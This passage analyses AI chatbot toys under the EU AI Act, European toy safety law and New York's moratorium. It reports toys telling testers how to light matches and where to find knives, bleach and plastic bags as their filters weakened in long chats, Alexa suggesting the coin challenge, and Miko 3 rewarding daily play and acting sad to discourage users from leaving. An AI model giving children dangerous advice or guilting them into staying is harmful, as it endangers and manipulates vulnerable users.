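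OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear. The bear was back on sale by the following month and no longer explained how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a news report on PIRG's follow-up tests.

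### The tests of 2026

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its next annual report. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two other toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, told the researchers where to find dangerous objects. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. The panda listed ten places to look for knives and gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

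The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, named likely places to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags. After its answer about plastic bags, it added, "Let's try checking those spots." That is closer to encouragement than anything Kumma said about matches, because the bunny suggested acting on its answer, although a researcher had raised the subject.

Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, reported on 27 November that a toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. This fault differs from the one in the Commission's example because the tester supplied the dangerous idea. It is still serious, since an older brother could use such a toy to give a toddler dares in a friendly voice.

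The report appeared during a campaign against AI toys in which 52 members of the British parliament asked the government to stop sales until the toys are proven safe. Three weeks earlier, Mortimer (2026) had reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

*AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in a BBC test from the same month, a plush toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with a message meant for somebody at risk of self-harm. The Hungarian news report *„Nem tudok segíteni a megölésedben* (Ancsy, 2026) adds that the BBC tested two toys, and that this one, a rabbit, told the tester to contact a helpline or a trusted adult and later apologised for its mistake. The BBC also had families try the toys at home,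 and the children got no dangerous replies. The rabbit's answer could well frighten a child, but it came from a safety feature triggered by the wrong question and didn't encourage anything dangerous.

### Alexa and the coin

The closest real event to the Commission's example happened before all of these tests and involved Alexa, Amazon's general voice assistant, rather than a toy. In December 2021, the BBC reported that a ten-year-old girl in the United States had asked Alexa for a challenge. Alexa suggested that she plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs, which could have electrocuted her. Her mother was in the room and objected at once, and the girl was unhurt. Alexa had found the challenge on the web. Amazon said it had fixed the error.

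The girl asked only for a challenge. The system introduced the danger, as the doll does in the Commission's example. This happened eight months after the Commission published the example, so the behaviour it describes was less far-fetched than critics thought.

### Whether the exploitation ban would apply

These cases all involve an AI system that a company supplies, so they all meet that condition of the exploitation ban. The table applies the other three conditions as if the Act had covered each case. It also includes the methods Miko 3 used in 2025 to keep users playing, because they resemble the Commission's examples of exploitation.

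| Case | What set it off | Exploits age | Distorts behaviour | Significant harm likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma explains matches | A question | Doubtful | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Alilo bunny suggests looking for plastic bags | A question | Doubtful | Arguable | Arguable |
| Toy repeats the balcony request | The tester's own words | Probably missing | Doubtful | Met if a child obeys |
| Alexa suggests the coin challenge | A request for a challenge | Probably missing | Arguable | Met if a child obeys |
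| Miko 3 rewards daily play and resists goodbyes | Playing, or trying to leave | Probably met | Arguable | Not shown |

It is doubtful that Kumma distorts a child's behaviour, because a child who asks how to light a match has already thought of lighting one. The bear tells her how, but that may not change what she wants to do. The coin challenge is different, since hardly any ten-year-old would think of it alone. Only adult testers got the dangerous answers from the toys, so nobody knows how many children would follow the advice, and an authority would need some evidence of that.

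Exploitation is the harder condition, and there are two ways to read it.

On the broad reading, a harmful effect is enough. If a child burns herself following a toy bear's advice, the ban can apply even though nobody planned the answer. Article 5 covers systems with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the 2025 Guidelines define exploitation by what a system objectively does. Small children trust a friendly bear and are bad at judging danger. Kumma even introduced itself to the researchers as "your best AI friend". A company that puts a chatbot built for adults into such a bear profits from that trust, whatever it intended.

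On the narrow reading, an accidental reply is not exploitation. The words "or the effect" belong to the condition about behaviour, and an authority must also prove exploitation as a separate condition. Kumma would have given an adult much the same instructions, so it is hard to say that its answer made use of the child's age. If accidental replies counted as exploitation, almost any harmful mistake by a children's product could become a prohibited practice, and the exploitation condition would add nothing to the test.

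The narrow reading is better for a single reply, because it leaves no part of the article redundant. It is less convincing when the same fault recurs. PIRG got sexually explicit answers from the Alilo bunny in 2025, and the company said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review, but the bunny gave such answers again in 2026. After that, the company can no longer say the answers were unexpected, and the Commission reasons in the Guidelines that knowingly leaving a harmful fault in place can amount to exploitation. Alilo could reply that it tried to fix the problem and failed. The repeated fault also concerned sex, so it doesn't prove that the company knew about the plastic bags.

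Miko 3 has the opposite problem. Murray and colleagues found that it gave users a "Daily Bonus" of virtual gems for each day they played with it. When a researcher asked whether she could go, the robot displayed a scared expression, shook its body and suggested another activity. When asked how it would feel if she left, it said it "would feel very sad".

Like the doll, these features use a child's love of rewards and her sympathy for a friend. But Miko 3 gave its gems for playing, not for climbing bookcases, and the tests did not show significant harm from the extra play. An authority would need evidence of lost sleep, compulsive use or an unhealthy attachment. The company seems to have improved the robot since then. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that the robot protested less often in PIRG's latest tests when researchers ended a conversation,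 and that parents can turn the chatbot off.

A toy that combined Kumma's dangerous information with Miko 3's rewards would closely resemble the one in the Guidelines. Kumma did not reward anybody for using the information it gave, and Miko 3's rewards were not tied to anything dangerous.

### The rules for toys that are not banned

A toy that Article 5 does not ban may still be a high-risk system, but only if an outside body has to assess the toy and its AI counts as either the toy itself or a safety component.

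Under the current 2009 Toy Safety Directive, manufacturers can usually assess their own toys if they follow official European standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise an outside body has to examine the toy. Toy standards mainly deal with hazards such as small parts, flammable fabric and toxic chemicals. If they don't cover what a chatbot might tell a child, there is a good case for an outside examination, and the toy could then be high-risk. A manufacturer might answer that conversation isn't a safety component. That argument seems weak for a toy bear that explains to a five-year-old how to use matches, but because of it the status of many AI toys is unclear.

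The answer will matter more from 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules for AI in products take effect. The rules were due to start in August 2027, but the 2026 amendments delayed them. Until they start, a company can sell an AI toy without meeting any of the high-risk requirements.

The new Toy Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will replace the directive, but most of its rules apply only from 1 August 2030. It requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health from digital toys, which the old directive does not mention. This requirement could cover a robot that makes a child feel guilty for leaving, even if nobody could prove the significant harm that Article 5 of the AI Act requires.

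Authorities can act on dangerous advice from toys before 2030. The directive already requires that toys do not endanger children when they use them in a foreseeable way, taking account of how children behave. Asking a talking bear a question is clearly foreseeable. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, fills gaps in the rules for particular products. It requires authorities to consider children as a group at special risk and to look at a product's ability to learn and change.

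Neither law requires proof that the toy exploited anyone or distorted their behaviour. An authority has to show that the toy is unsafe, and can then order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. For Kumma's remarks about matches or the balcony toy, this route is much more promising than Article 5. But it has been tested less on speech than on physical hazards such as loose buttons, and a manufacturer might argue that a sentence cannot make a toy unsafe.

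### Who has removed toys so far

As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have acted against a toy under Article 5. One reason is that enforcement began recently, and another is probably that exploitation is difficult to prove. It can also be hard to find somebody to hold responsible. The BBC, for example, could not identify the maker of the rabbit it tested.

Companies have acted faster than regulators. OpenAI cut off FoloToy within days of PIRG's report. The advocacy group Fairplay says that in late 2026 Amazon removed toys by Miko, Curio, Alilo, GoLabs and other brands from its website. Fairplay and more than 150 other organisations and experts had asked Amazon to do so. Giella reports that Amazon now requires brands to get approval before they sell AI toys on its site. But companies can also reverse such decisions quickly. The campaign group Set@16 told Mortimer that a toy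 rabbit that had given sexual answers was off sale in Britain for only about 48 hours.

### New York's ban on a kind of toy

New York's rule is much simpler than the EU's. On 24 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year moratorium on making, distributing and selling AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. It takes effect on 22 February 2027. Companies that break it face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*). California has passed a four-year moratorium, which starts on 1 January 2027 and covers toys for children under 16.

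The original version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, defines a chatbot toy as a children's toy with a built-in "AI companion". An authority would have to show that a product fits this definition, but not that it exploited a child, changed her behaviour or was likely to injure her. Kumma's answers about matches would be irrelevant, because the bear would be illegal even if it talked only about harmless subjects.

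This makes the New York law easier to enforce, but it could also ban toys that the AI Act would allow, such as a well-tested bear that helps a six-year-old practise Spanish. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, supports the moratorium as a pause but told Giella there could be room for toys that are "really educational tools".

The EU's ban is wider than New York's moratorium in other ways. It has no expiry date, and it isn't limited to toys or to children under 13. An app that rewarded a 14-year-old for climbing onto roofs could break the EU's exploitation ban, but the moratorium wouldn't cover it. The moratorium also wouldn't have covered the Amazon Echo that suggested the coin challenge, because a smart speaker isn't a toy.
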